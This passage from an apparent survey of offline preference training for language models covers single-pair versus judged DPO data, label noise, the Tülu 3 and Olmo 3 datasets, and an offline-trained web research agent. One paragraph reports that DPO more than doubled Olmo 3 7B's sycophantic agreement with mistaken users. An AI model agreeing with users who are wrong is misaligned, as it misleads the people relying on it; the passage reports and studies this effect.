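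This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, whose single-pair data matched judged data on OLMo 2 7B as well as on Tülu. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the conflict, since their Tülu model gained 7 to 11 points on the four tests that Curci and colleagues used for OLMo 2 1B. But the two studies used different student models and different pairs of models to write the responses. Single-pair data may work only for some combinations of these models, so a developer should first compare it with judged data on a small scale.

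### Wrong labels and the number of pairs

Labelling the larger model's response as the preferred one gives noisy data. GPT-4o agreed with these labels on 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' pairs, but relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o left the average score about the same (62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels). The errors seem to have mattered little as long as the larger model was better on average. Heavier noise does more harm. In the experiments on DP3O, flipping 30% of labels at random lowered DPO's result by over 12 points. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reduces noise by dropping every pair whose rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. This removes labels that the scoring model's scores contradict, but would keep errors caused by a bias that the model shares with the labels.

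More pairs don't always help either. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2's) open models, found that DPO's results did not rise steadily with the size of the dataset, and Ai2 tuned the size like any other setting. The subjects of the prompts were also a poor guide to which scores would improve. Adding more programming prompts lowered scores on programming tests, so Ai2 tried nine mixtures and kept the best.

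### How Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 built their datasets

Tülu 3's developers started with 271,000 prompts. Several strong models answered them, GPT-4o scored the answers, and each preference pair matched the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues estimate that the scoring cost about $10,000. DPO on this dataset raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.2 to 32.8 and its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 31.2% to 42.6%.

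Olmo 3 includes Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. For Think, the team made 200,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. Training a 7-billion-parameter development model to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. This matches the pattern Geng and colleagues describe, although here the chosen responses came from a model stronger than the one being trained.

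The Instruct dataset has about 260,000 pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), half of the single-turn pairs came from the same two Qwen models and half from a GPT judge, and another 10,000 pairs came from longer conversations. The team first tried to modernise the UltraFeedback method with a newer judge and newer models, but this gave worse results than the previous Olmo dataset. They suspected that nearly all the new responses were good, which left little contrast. The judged pairs became useful once the team always included responses from weaker models and used the worst response as the rejected one. To stop the model from learning to ramble, they also dropped chat pairs whose responses differed by more than 100 tokens.

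The table shows scores after fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| Think 32B | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 |

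DPO produced the largest rise in win rate for all three models, and reinforcement learning then lowered it while improving mathematics and instruction-following. DPO still seems worth doing first. In a test on Think 7B, reinforcement learning after DPO reached an average of 74.1, compared with 71.9 without DPO, though each figure comes from one run.

But DPO also more than doubled the rate at which Olmo 3 7B agreed with users who were wrong (sycophantic agreement), which these scores don't capture. Training on the Qwen pairs alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. The pairs are public, so outsiders can investigate such effects. Ai2 describes how the company Goodfire used the pairs to study what the model had learned from them.

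### A research agent trained on 21,000 pairs

Offline preference data can also train agents, which carry out a task over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches the web to answer difficult questions. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 33,000 records of successful searches by stronger models. This model then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. The team paired the top two attempts with the bottom two, which gave four pairs per task, and kept the pairs with a clear difference in score. This left about 21,000 pairs for DPO, all generated by the same model that DPO would train.

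The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly. WebExplorer, an agent of the same size, also used online reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, fine-tuned | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
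| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, but only by 1 to 4 points, so most of the agent's ability came from the earlier stages. OffSeeker and WebExplorer each lead on three benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues describe OffSeeker as competitive with online-trained agents with about 30 billion parameters. That is true of the older ones, but OffSeeker is far behind the best, such as Tongyi DeepResearch, which scores 70.9 on GAIA and 43.4 on the English BrowseComp.

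The main attraction of offline training is its lower cost. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps of online training cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They put OffSeeker's search fees during training at zero, but this excludes the searches needed to create its data. Simulated search also avoids live web searches. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments.
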